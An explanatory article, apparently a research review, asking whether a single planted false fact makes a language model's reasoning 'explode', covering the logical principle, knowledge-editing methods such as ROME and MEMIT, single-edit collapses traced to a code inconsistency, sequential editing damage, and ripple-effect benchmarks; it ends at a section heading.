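# Does one planted contradiction spread through a language model's reasoning?

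## What explosion means in logic, and what would count as it in a language model

The principle of explosion is the rule in classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, that a contradiction entails every statement. Someone who accepts both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" can derive that the moon is made of cheese, and also that it isn't. Logicians also call the rule *ex contradictione quodlibet*, "from a contradiction, anything".

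A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. It also picks up facts about the world, which it stores in its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Researchers can plant a false statement in a model, so that it places the Space Needle in London instead of Seattle. The planted fact then contradicts other facts the model still stores. If the model worked like classical logic, that one fact would ruin all of its answers. Experiments can test whether anything like this happens, but first we need to decide what would count as explosion in a language model, which isn't obvious.

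### The proof, and how to block it

Suppose that P and not-P both hold, and let Q be any statement whatever.

1. P (given)
2. Not-P (given)
3. P or Q (from 1, since an "or" statement is true as soon as one side is)
4. Q (from 2 and 3, since line 2 rules out the first side)

The proof works for any Q, so the same four lines also prove not-Q. William of Soissons found the argument in the twelfth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), and it is now named after the logician C. I. Lewis.

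Paraconsistent logics lack the rule, and they block the proof in different places. The logic LP adds a third truth value, "both true and false". If P has that value and Q is only false, then P, not-P and "P or Q" all count as true but Q does not, so line 4 fails. Other systems allow only conclusions that follow from some consistent part of the premises, and relevant logics require the premises and conclusion to share some subject matter. *Qiana* (2026), a formal language for describing what people believe, blocks explosion only within contexts, such as one person's beliefs. A contradiction in the main theory would still prove that Elvis is alive. But Romeo can believe that Juliet is dead, that she has a pulse and that whoever has a pulse is alive, without anything about Elvis following.

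People often work with contradictions. In Niels Bohr's model of the atom, an electron circles the nucleus without radiating energy, but Maxwell's equations, which were part of the same theory, require it to radiate. Physicists did not infer every statement from this contradiction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this as a sign that their reasoning was paraconsistent. In *Explosion and Reasoning*, Sgaravatti (2025) disagrees, because entailment is a relation between statements and does not oblige anyone to believe everything their beliefs entail. A person who notices an absurd consequence may do better to drop a premise. Explosion could therefore be valid even though the physicists were sensible not to infer everything. Likewise, if a language model does not infer arbitrary statements from a contradiction, that does not show that it uses a paraconsistent logic.

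### Why a language model need not explode

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It has no list of accepted statements and no built-in routine that applies lines 3 and 4 to them. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) points out that a transformer, the design behind today's models, does not come with an explicit list of contradictions either.

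To ask whether a model's beliefs are consistent, one first needs a way to get from tokens to statements. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose asking the model "Is it the case that p?" and adding up the probability of every way of assenting, as(p), and every way of dissenting, ds(p). The model's credence in p, its strength of belief, is then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

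Suppose a model is asked whether A is true, and it gives a probability of 0.60 to assent, 0.15 to dissent, and the rest to evasions. Its credence in A is 0.60/0.75 = 0.8. When asked about not-A, it gives 0.56 to assent and 0.24 to dissent, so its credence in not-A is 0.56/0.80 = 0.7. The model is incoherent about A because the two credences add up to 1.5, and under probability theory they must add up to 1.

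The model's credence in an unrelated statement B, such as "copper conducts electricity", comes from a separate question and a separate computation that uses neither 0.8 nor 0.7. That credence could be 0.95 or 0.05, and the incoherence about A would be the same.

Suppose a system assigns probability 0.8 to A and 0.7 to not-A, keeps both numbers, and applies the inequalities of probability theory to each step of the four-line proof. "A or B" is at least as probable as A, so it gets at least 0.8. B must then get at least 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5, and the same steps give that minimum to not-B and every other statement. With coherent probabilities, A and not-A sum to 1, so the minimum is zero. Explosion therefore has a counterpart in probabilities, but only for a system that carries out these steps, and predicting tokens does not automatically involve them.

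Language models contradict themselves even when no one has planted a contradiction. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to verify claims from two sets of factual questions and, separately, to refute them. In about 30% of cases, the models both verified and refuted the same claim. Some of these contradictions may come from the prompts, since asking a model to refute a claim encourages it to do so. Still, a model that exploded at its first contradiction would be useless even without a planted one.

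Unrelated answers can still change, because the same weights produce the answers about A and B. Changing the weights to alter the answer about A can also alter the answer about B, for reasons unrelated to logic.

### Where explosion is literal

The classical rule applies literally in one setting, where a program passes a language model's statements to a classical theorem prover. Many provers test a conclusion Q by adding not-Q to the premises and searching for a contradiction. If the premises already contain one, the search can succeed whatever Q is.

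Allen and colleagues built a reasoner that avoids explosion. They tested it on a medication knowledge base of 228 statements, with 28 general rules, some of them deliberately wrong, and 200 assertions about individual drugs. The reasoner derived 712 further statements, and GPT-4o judged each one. For example, one bad rule made all benzodiazepines non-addictive, so the reasoner concluded that Valium is non-addictive, which GPT-4o refuted. There were 92 such clashes, 25 of them over opioids that the rules had declared non-addictive. Because the logic was paraconsistent, each clash was confined to its own conclusion and the knowledge base as a whole remained usable. Allen and colleagues did not run a classical reasoner for comparison, but it follows from classical logic that one would face explosion. The risk of explosion in such a system comes from the prover, a component that a language model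 answering on its own does not have.

### Ought a model's beliefs to cohere?

Philosophers disagree about whether incoherence in a model is a fault. Hofweber and colleagues argue that it depends on how the model was trained. A model trained only to predict text is meant to match that text, and text from the internet contradicts itself, so the model may be performing well even if it gives both p and not-p a probability above 50%. But developers usually train a model further, using human raters who reward truthful answers, among other things. Once truth is a goal of training, coherence is required too. The argument for this requirement goes back to the philosopher James Joyce and applies to the numbers above.

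The squared distance between a set of credences and the truth measures their inaccuracy, so a lower score is better. Credences of 0.8 in A and 0.7 in not-A score 0.04 + 0.49 = 0.53 if A is true and 0.64 + 0.09 = 0.73 if it is false. The coherent pair 0.55 and 0.45 scores 0.405 and 0.605. The coherent pair scores better whether A is true or false, so a system that aims at truth has no reason to keep the incoherent one. Switching to the coherent pair changes only the credences in A and not-A, so the credence in B can stay the same.

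Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, are more hopeful that models can meet the standard. They trained small models from scratch on an artificial language that can only express orderings, such as "a comes before b". The models started out globally inconsistent even when their training texts were consistent. One possible reason is the voting paradox. If three texts order the items abc, bca and cab, then two put a before b, two put b before c, and two put c before a, so the majority orderings form a cycle. Further training on text the models had generated themselves gradually made their credences more coherent, and the models then also updated related beliefs on new evidence roughly as they should. This is evidence that a network can acquire something like orderly belief revision, though the language had no "and", "or" or "not",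 and the result required a special training procedure.

Hofweber and colleagues describe editing a model as an outside modification rather than a change the model makes in response to evidence. They think the result still ought to be coherent. The edit itself does not ensure coherence.

### Planting a fact

Most experiments represent facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Beyoncé, latest album, *Cowboy Carter*). Researchers plant a false fact by changing the object. A false triple need not be contradictory in itself, since a tower in London could be called the Space Needle, but placing the Space Needle in London contradicts other things the model has learned about Seattle.

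Experimenters plant a contradiction in three main ways. Knowledge editing changes a few of the model's weights directly, so that it gives a new answer about one fact. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen texts, sometimes on thousands of machine-written documents that all treat a false statement as true. The third way is to put the false statement in the prompt, the text that a user gives the model to respond to, which leaves the weights unchanged. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the simplest case, a factual question that follows the sentence "The capital of France is London". A prompt can also contain both sides of the contradiction. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave models a chain of if-then rules and a premise that denies one of its links. In classical logic, every answer follows from these statements taken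 together.

What happens next falls under one of three headings, which the Space Needle can illustrate.

| | Which city is the Space Needle in? | Which country is it in? | What is the capital of Japan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before planting | Seattle | United States | Tokyo |
| Containment | London | United States | Tokyo |
| Orderly spread | London | United Kingdom | Tokyo |
| Disorderly spread | London | either | Osaka, or gibberish |

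In containment, the model repeats the planted fact but its other answers stay the same, which leaves it inconsistent. In orderly spread, the model changes its other answers as a careful person would after coming to believe the new fact. In disorderly spread, answers with no logical link to the planted fact change. In literal explosion, the model would agree with every statement and its denial. Disorderly spread is the closest thing to this that we could expect to observe, and a contradiction is only one of its possible causes.

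### Measuring the spread

Locality is the percentage of sampled unrelated questions that a model answers the same way after an edit. Containment and orderly spread both produce high locality, so distinguishing them requires separate questions about the edit's consequences. Locality also depends on which questions are sampled, and a few hundred about other people's birthplaces can miss damage to arithmetic or grammar.

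Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so it can be computed without asking the model questions. It is *e* raised to the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. A sudden jump in perplexity means that the model has lost general language ability, which has happened after real edits to a single fact.

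A model may affirm a statement in one setting and reject it in another, so its answers alone can mislead about what it holds to be true. Researchers therefore also examine its activations, the numbers the network computes while processing a text. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of these numbers to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true. Researchers fit the weights on statements they know to be true or false, then apply the probe to the planted fact. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* distinguishes false statements from those that could not coherently be true. Because a probe learns whatever separates its training examples, one trained to detect falsehood may not detect impossibility.

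A measure of damage is hard to interpret without a matched control, which is the same procedure with a harmless fact. Suppose a model's score on general questions falls from 80% to 71% after fine-tuning on a falsehood, but also falls to 72% after the same amount of fine-tuning on a true statement. The procedure then accounts for eight of the nine points lost. Using a true fact the model already knows shows the effect of training alone. Using a new fact that conflicts with nothing also includes the effect of novelty, and only damage beyond that can be attributed to the contradiction. For a contradiction planted in a prompt, the matching control is a neutral sentence of similar length.

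### Which other answers ought to change?

Telling orderly spread from disorderly spread requires knowing which answers should change. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) shows that often nobody knows. If a model is edited to say that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from some third country, and there is no agreed way to choose. So if the edited model calls Obama a Canadian, a tester cannot say whether that is a consequence of the edit or a malfunction. Edits that deny a fact raise the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the new address could be almost anywhere.

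The consequences of a more far-fetched claim are even harder to work out. If the moon were made of cheese, it is unclear whether the Apollo missions brought back cheese and reported it as rock. Many links between facts are also a matter of degree. Learning that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate should change the probability that it is venomous, but experts may disagree about how much. What is reasonable also depends on the model's other beliefs, which the tester would have to know. Hase and colleagues add that an edit arrives without a source or surrounding conversation, which a person would use to decide how seriously to take a surprising claim.

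To get around this problem, the researchers built an artificial world in which the right answer can be computed. They generated a corpus of 204 million tokens from 100,000 facts in the database Wikidata, with known dependencies between facts, so that a person's place of education makes some occupations likelier. They trained a small transformer on the corpus from scratch and fitted a Bayesian model, an idealised reasoner that follows the rules of probability, to the same data. Then they edited facts in the transformer and compared its answers with the Bayesian model's. One edit changed a woman's place of education to San Salvador University, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The transformer learned the new university but did not update her likely occupation to match.

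Nearly every edit succeeded. When an edit should have changed another answer about the same subject, the edited model got that answer right 1% of the time, while its accuracy on other subjects changed by at most about one percentage point. The model also broke the rule that p(not A) = 1 − p(A), by almost as much before the edit (0.22 on the paper's measure) as after it (0.23). It was tiny by current standards and seems never to have learned what "not" means, so this last result may not carry over to larger models. In this experiment, though, adding a contradiction to an already incoherent model hardly changed its answers about other subjects, so the contradiction was contained.

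## The single edit that made whole models collapse

Edits sometimes do more damage to larger models than they did to the tiny transformer that Hase and colleagues edited. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, changed one fact in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, to make it name Elon Musk as the buyer of Twitter. The edited model could no longer write coherent text, and it did little better than guessing on three standard tests. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, had found such cases shortly before and named them disabling edits. Of all the results on planted facts, this one looks most like explosion, because one planted statement damaged the model's answers in general.

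### How often it happened

Yang and colleagues tried four editing methods on three models. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) rewrites one layer of the network, and its successor MEMIT spreads the change over several layers. MEND uses a small helper network to predict the weight changes. The fourth method is fine-tuning with a cap on how far any weight can change. They took the edits from CounterFact, which holds 21,919 false statements, and ZsRE, a collection of questions and answers.

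Every edit started from a fresh copy of the model, so damage could not build up. After each edit, Yang and colleagues measured perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences and counted anything above 1,000 as a collapse. The unedited models scored between 37 and 68. When they used ROME to plant facts from CounterFact, 77 edits collapsed GPT-2-XL, 85 collapsed GPT-J and 21 collapsed Llama2-7b. That is fewer than 4 in 1,000 edits for each model. Yang and colleagues suspect that earlier evaluations missed the problem because they reported averages or tested only a sample.

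The table gives the scores of the worst-damaged copy of each model. In PIQA, the model picks the more sensible of two solutions to a physical problem. In HellaSwag, it picks the best of four endings to a passage, and in LAMBADA, it predicts the last word of a text.

| | PIQA (%) | HellaSwag (%) | LAMBADA (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50 | 25 | 0 | – |
| GPT-2-XL, before | 70.8 | 40.0 | 44.6 | 68 |
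| GPT-2-XL, after one edit | 52.7 | 25.7 | 0 | 179,838 |
| GPT-J, before | 75.4 | 49.5 | 61.4 | 50 |
| GPT-J, after one edit | 51.9 | 26.2 | 0 | 184,391 |
| Llama2-7b, before | 78.5 | 57.1 | 68.1 | 37 |
| Llama2-7b, after one edit | 50.9 | 26.1 | 0.1 | 7,751 |

Scores at the level of guessing point to something cruder than literal explosion: the models' answers had almost stopped depending on the questions.

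Locality, the usual check for side effects, can miss a collapse completely. One ROME edit to GPT-2-XL replaced Apple with Microsoft as the maker of Motion. Perplexity rose to 6,275 and the PIQA score fell to 54.6%, yet locality was a perfect 1. Another edit changed Vanderbilt University's location from Nashville to Toronto. That model performed as well as the original, with a perplexity of 68 and a PIQA score of 70.8%, but its locality was 0. Yang and colleagues attribute these failures to the small sample of questions and the triviality of the task, which is to complete a few tokens.

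### How ROME writes a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME's formula, which we need to understand what went wrong. Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward block with two weight matrices, and ROME treats the second, W, as a lookup table. The first matrix turns the subject, say "Space Needle", into a list of numbers called the key, k. Multiplying W by k gives another list, the value, which carries the model's stored information about the Space Needle to later layers.

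To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris". Then it replaces W with

W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The correction, v − Wk, is the difference between the target value and the value the layer currently gives. C summarises which directions keys usually point in, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying k by the inverse of C turns it away from the directions that other keys use most, so the edit has less effect on the layer's output for those keys. The correction is a column and (C⁻¹k)ᵀ is a row, so their product is a matrix of rank one, hence the method's name. The denominator is a single number that scales this matrix so that the new W maps k to exactly v.

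The formula also gives the side effects. For any other key q, the layer's output changes by the same correction times

(C⁻¹k)ᵀq / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

This fraction is 1 when q is the Space Needle's own key. For most other keys it should be close to 0.

A subject's key depends on the words before it. Meng and colleagues therefore put each of 50 short random texts in front of the subject and averaged the resulting keys, so that the edit would work in different contexts.

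### Two kinds of key in one formula

The published formula uses this averaged key throughout, but the published code did not. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, looked for a flaw in the mathematics, found none, and then read the code. In two places it used the bare key, the one the subject gets with no text in front of it. Writing u for the bare key, the change that the code actually made was

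(v − Wu)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀu).

Usually u and k are similar and nobody notices the difference. But if they point in very different directions, the denominator can be close to zero. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently found the same inconsistency and measured both parts of the fraction. In GPT-2-XL, the denominator averaged 9.60 for ordinary edits and 0.04 for edits that caused collapse. The size of the numerator averaged 80 for ordinary edits and 169 for those that caused collapse.

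Dividing these averages gives a rough size for the update: 80/9.60 is about 8, while 169/0.04 is about 4,200. The update is therefore about 500 times too large, mostly because the denominator is 240 times too small. The numerator is only about twice as large. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli found a similar ratio in their experiments, where a disabling edit moved the layer about 400 times as far from its original weights as a normal edit did.

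If an unrelated key q has (C⁻¹k)ᵀq = 0.1, an ordinary edit shifts the layer's output for q by 0.1/9.60 of the correction, or about 1%. With a denominator of 0.04, the edit shifts it by 2.5 times the correction. The same happens to other words passing through the layer, so the later layers receive mostly noise.

The edited model still gets the planted fact right. When q equals u, the fraction is exactly 1 however small the denominator is, so the layer returns v as intended. An edit can therefore pass the test for success while ruining the model.

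### Why the first word mattered

Nearly all the collapses in GPT-2-XL and GPT-J involved a one-token subject at the start of the prompt, as in "Spain is located in Antarctica" or "Minecraft, created by IBM". These models process text from left to right, so the first token's key can't reflect any other text in the prompt. In GPT-2-XL, the first tokens of different prompts end up with almost the same key. Their keys are on average 0.58 from their common centre, against 13.9 for later tokens. A one-token subject at the start of a prompt therefore has an unusual bare key, while its averaged key, computed with other text in front, is normal. Putting random text before the prompts made the bare keys normal too.

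Llama2-7b, Llama3-8b and Mistral-7b did not have these particular collapses because they insert a special start token before every text, so the subject is never the first token. When that token was removed, they collapsed too. It is only partly clear why the first token's key is so unusual. Part of the reason is probably that the first token cannot use information from other tokens, since the encoder of T5, which reads in both directions, does not show the same anomaly. Giving the first token the position code of the second reduced the damage in GPT-2-XL but not in GPT-J.

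The 21 collapses in Llama2-7b have a different trigger. The subjects of those edits end in a full stop, as "Call Cobbs, Jr." does in an edit about the musician. Nobody has explained why this triggers a collapse, and the same edits did no harm to GPT-2-XL, GPT-J, Mistral-7b or Llama3-8b.

### Removing the collapse and keeping the falsehood

Using the averaged key everywhere prevented the collapse. In GPT-2-XL, the highest perplexity after any of the collapse-causing edits fell from 26,085 to 71, compared with 69 for the unedited model. But the corrected edits mostly failed to implant the falsehood. GPT-2-XL gave the false answer to the plain question in only 5% of these cases, so this first test cannot show that learning a falsehood is harmless.

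Yang and colleagues closed the hole by putting a random text in front of the test question, which gives the subject the kind of key that the edit had targeted. GPT-2-XL and GPT-J then gave the false answer every time, and Llama2-7b did so in 91% of cases. The contradiction was in the weights and the model still worked. (The edits carried over poorly to rephrased questions, with success rates between 17% and 33%.)

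r-ROME, the corrected method in *Rebuilding ROME*, also remained effective over many successive edits. Gupta and colleagues edited 5,000 CounterFact statements into GPT-J one after another. At the end, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 98% of the facts with r-ROME, compared with 62% with the original code.

### Was the contradiction to blame?

The formula is the best evidence that the edit's falsity did not cause the collapse. The denominator contains two keys for the subject and nothing about the object, so it is the same for "Spain is located in Europe" and "Spain is located in Antarctica". A true statement in that position would therefore run into the same near-division by zero. The object affects the numerator, but that accounts for only a factor of two.

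The Twitter edit is an example. Musk did buy Twitter in 2022, after GPT-J's release, so the edit brought the model up to date, yet the model still collapsed. This is only one case, and Yang and colleagues did not test a full set of true statements with one-word subjects, which would have been the matched control. They did run the reverse test, using ROME to insert falsehoods without the form that triggers collapse into Llama2-7b, one after another. After 107 ordinary CounterFact statements, chosen at random, perplexity rose from 37.3 to 37.5 and the PIQA score fell from 78.5% to 78.0%. If contradictions spread by themselves, 107 of them should have done more damage.

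The form of a statement also predicted collapse in a deliberate test. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write false statements that began with a well-known one-word subject, such as "Tesla's founder is Gates". Of these 1,392 statements, 469 collapsed GPT-2-XL, or about one in three, compared with about one in 285 in CounterFact as a whole.

A small replication in *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern after editing three new falsehoods into GPT-2-XL. "Sri Lanka is located to the south of Australia" did no damage, because its subject is longer than one token. "The capital of Germany is Paris" also did none, because its subject comes in the middle of the sentence. "China is located on the continent of Antarctica" raised perplexity 50-fold, and r-ROME removed the effect.

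### Many edits in a row

A single edit is safe once the code is right, but long series of edits still wreck models, and here the cause is harder to isolate because every further edit usually adds a further contradiction. Yang and colleagues also ran their four methods through the 107 statements that had caused a collapse in at least one model. This is what happened to Llama2-7b's perplexity, which started at 37:

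| Method | After 107 ordinary falsehoods | After 107 collapse-causing falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.5 | 119 billion |
| MEMIT | 99.8 | 68,500 |
| Capped fine-tuning | 2,170 | 2,120 |
| MEND | 44,600 | 40,700 |

Fine-tuning and MEND ruined the model on every list. MEMIT did not ruin it on the ordinary list, but the model's score on SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension test, dropped from 20% to 7%.

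Gupta and colleagues made longer series of edits to GPT-J and saw two phases. At first the model slowly lost earlier edits, and its answers about related subjects began to shift. Then it suddenly broke down, after between 100 and 1,000 edits with ROME and after about 1,400 with MEMIT. With ROME, a single disabling edit caused the breakdown, and that edit broke the model even when it came first. They found no such edit with MEMIT. The edit at which the model broke down was harmless on a fresh model, so the damage must have accumulated.

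In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how damage from repeated edits accumulates. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple input–output patterns of different strengths, and a few strong patterns account for much of the model's performance. In LLaMA3-8B, keeping only the strongest patterns, which make up 5% of the total strength, preserved about 63% of performance on language tests. Random noise aimed at the strong patterns did far more harm than equal noise aimed at weak ones. Random noise contains no facts, so contradiction could not have caused that harm. Repeated edits gradually distort the strong patterns. Over 10,000 MEMIT edits, the size of one GPT-J layer grew from 106 to 20,947.

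Their fix, REVIVE, deletes the part of each update that affects the strong patterns. With it, the growth stopped at 163. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3, MEMIT had planted 96% of the falsehoods with REVIVE and 62% without it, so the model with more contradictions was less damaged.

The same experiments include something close to a true-fact control, in which thousands of mostly correct edits also destroyed the model. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli describe the ZsRE answers as true, and LLaMA3 scored 36% on them before any editing, compared with 7% on CounterFact's false ones. After 10,000 MEMIT edits with ZsRE, its ZsRE score fell to 0.08%.

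### Do newer editors still collapse?

AlphaEdit, a more recent relative of MEMIT, restricts its changes to directions that a sample of existing knowledge does not use. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on LLaMA3, the model had collapsed by 3,000 edits with MEMIT and by 8,000 with AlphaEdit. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, used published settings and found that three of five pairings of editor and model fell to guessing level on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, after 1,000 edits. One of them, AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 27.5%, where guessing gives 25%. Throughout, every edit registered as a success and locality looked normal, so these measures still miss the collapse, as they did in 2024.

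*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest test of whether the number of contradictions matters. The researchers gave LLaMA3-8B-Instruct the same 10,000 CounterFact falsehoods either one at a time or all at once. The model broke after about 2,000 edits when the falsehoods were planted one at a time, with either MEMIT or AlphaEdit, but not when the editor solved for all 10,000 together. Their proof explains the difference by how much the weights can grow. The weights can grow in proportion to the number of edits if each edit ignores the earlier ones, and with the logarithm of that number if each edit takes account of the earlier keys. Solving for all the edits together keeps the growth below a fixed limit.

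They then derived a method that makes edits one at a time and matches the joint solution at every step. With it, Qwen3-8B scored 72.5% on MMLU after 1,000 edits and 70.5% after 10,000. But by their measure of locality, the model kept its original output on only 8.8% of the CounterFact test prompts, which means many other answers had changed even though its MMLU score stayed high.

Other methods teach the model new facts through training instead of editing its weights directly. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes one that introduces each fact through a story. Over five successive batches of edits, the models forgot a little of the earlier material but did not collapse, and their MMLU scores did not fall.

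One of Anand's controls suggests that content can matter. Anand repeated the editing with the answers shuffled, so that each question got the answer to a different one. After 1,000 such edits, the methods that compute their update by formula destroyed the model. With the normal false answers, MEMIT, one of those methods, had only lowered Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score from 62.8% to 60.5%. Both sets of answers contradict what the model had learned. A likely difference is that CounterFact replaces a city with another city, while shuffling may replace it with a profession, and making the model give the wrong kind of answer probably takes a larger update. If so, the damage depends on how badly the new answer fits the question.

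## Edits that do not reach their own consequences

Most single edits leave the model working, but after many of them it repeats the planted fact and otherwise reasons much as before. After an edit that moves Rome to France, for example, it may answer "France" when asked which country Rome is in and still put the Colosseum in Italy.

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) define an edit's ripple effect as the set of other triples that the model has to add, change or delete to match the world after the edit. They call the number of these triples the edit's severity. Giving the musician Prince a new sibling affects few other facts, while moving Rome to France affects many.

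### Moving Rome to France

We can work out part of the Rome edit's ripple effect by hand.

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is Rome in? | Italy | France |
| Which country is the Colosseum in? | Italy | France |
| What is the official language of the country Rome is in? | Italian | French |
| What is the capital of the country Rome is in? | Rome | Paris |
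| What is the currency in Rome? | Euro | Euro |
| Which river runs through Rome? | Tiber | Tiber |
| Which country is Milan in? | Italy | Italy |
| What is the capital of Italy? | Rome | Unclear |

The answer to the currency question is the euro whether the edit stays contained or spreads in an orderly way, because France uses the euro too. The last question has no agreed answer, which is the difficulty Hase and colleagues raised. Italy might have chosen a new capital, or its capital might be abroad.

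### Six tests of an edit

Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark, RippleEdits, from 2,000 recent true facts and 2,000 false ones, half of them about popular subjects. An edit might, for example, give Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 questions, grouped into six tests.

| Test | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's sibling is Prince |
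| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson, which is Prince's full name, has the same new sibling |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is still the same person |

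They scored only edits that had succeeded, and only questions that the model could answer before the edit. Even so, models with edited weights averaged between 38% and 66%. Nearly all of them passed the aliasing test. These are GPT-2-XL's scores on four of the others, in per cent:

| Method | Logical generalisation | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
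| MEND | 39.1 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 34.4 |
| ROME | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 37.6 |
| MEMIT | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 | 39.1 |

The last column is inconsistent with containment. Those answers should have stayed the same, and the model had them right before the edit, yet about 60% or more of them became wrong. The edits failed to change what they should have changed and also made the model wrong about other facts concerning the same subject.

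Edits also seem less likely to reach their logical consequences when the subject has many facts attached to it, as popular subjects do. When edited with ROME, GPT-J scored 53.8% on logical generalisation for random subjects but 5.5% for popular ones.

Cohen and colleagues got better results with a much simpler method, putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". This beat ROME by 29 percentage points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. With the same method, GPT-3 averaged 83% on recent facts, 90% on random ones and 78% on popular ones. It was weak at logical generalisation, scoring 31% on popular subjects, partly because it often did not answer.

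RippleEdits only covers facts within two links of the edit, so it would not reveal, for example, that an edit to the capital of France had changed the model's answer about the population of Poland.

### What edited models answer instead

When an edit fails to spread, the model often gives something other than its old answer. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures of ROME on LLaMA. The model gave its old answer in 20.5% of them, a non-answer such as "unknown" in 45%, and a wrong object or unrelated text in 34.5%.

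Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, recorded examples from Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning on one false fact at a time:

| Planted fact | Question | Model's answer | Consistent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gelato comes from Portugal | What is the capital of the country gelato comes from? | Rome | Lisbon |
| The skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia | What is the official language of her country? | Latvia | Latvian |
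| Brian O'Nolan wrote *The Comedy of Errors* | Where did its author study? | Oxford University | University College Dublin |

"Rome" is the old answer, so the gelato edit did not spread in this case. "Latvia" is the planted answer, repeated where it doesn't belong. "Oxford University" is wrong for O'Nolan and also for Shakespeare, who did not go to university.

The second kind of error, over-application of the edited answer, made up between 25% and 56% of the errors on questions like these in Shi's experiments. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, measured how often it hides a correct answer. Among the questions that GPT-J would have got right if the edited answer had been struck from its output, that answer had displaced the right one in 3.2% of cases before editing, 29.8% after a ROME edit in layer 5, and 55.8%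 when they wrote the same fact into six layers. They suspect that ROME adds a stronger signal on top of the old fact without erasing it. In 46% of cases, the original answer was still among the model's ten most likely tokens.

### Facts that move together

Why does an edit carry some facts along and not others? Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for the explanation in how the model stores facts. For each fact, they computed a gradient, a list of how much the probability of the answer would change if each weight changed slightly. They then compared the gradients of two facts, x and y, with questions q and answers a:

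similarity(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y)).

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If an edit moves the weights a small distance along the gradient of x, the probability of y's answer changes by roughly that distance times the length of y's gradient times the cosine. This calculation is the same whether or not y follows logically from x. If the cosine is 0.8 for one related fact and 0.02 for another, and their gradients are equally long, the probability of the first answer changes about 40 times as much as that of the second.

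The correlation between this similarity and success on the RippleEdits questions reached 0.85 in tests of ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2-XL and LLaMA2-7B. The measure also accounts for three odd failures. Qin and colleagues illustrate two of them with an edit that makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria.

Models edited to make Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients of a fact and its denial were very similar, so an edit that makes one more probable does the same for the other. The models also tended to output "Syria" when prompted for the language DiCaprio speaks. For that prompt, the gradient for "Syria" was closer to the edited fact's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was. In Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, an edit in one language rarely carried over to the other, and the gradient similarities between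 the two languages were close to zero.

The paper's abstract attributes all three failures to low similarity, but its data on negation show high similarity. This does not refute the account, because negation fails when two statements change in the same direction instead of in opposite directions.

The evidence is only correlational. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) compares five editing methods using a different measure of closeness, the distance between facts in the edited layer. Facts at a moderate distance were updated more often than distant ones, but very close facts could do worse when they needed different new answers. Facts that pre-training had tied together were also more likely to change together, though this too is a correlation.

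### The second step comes too late

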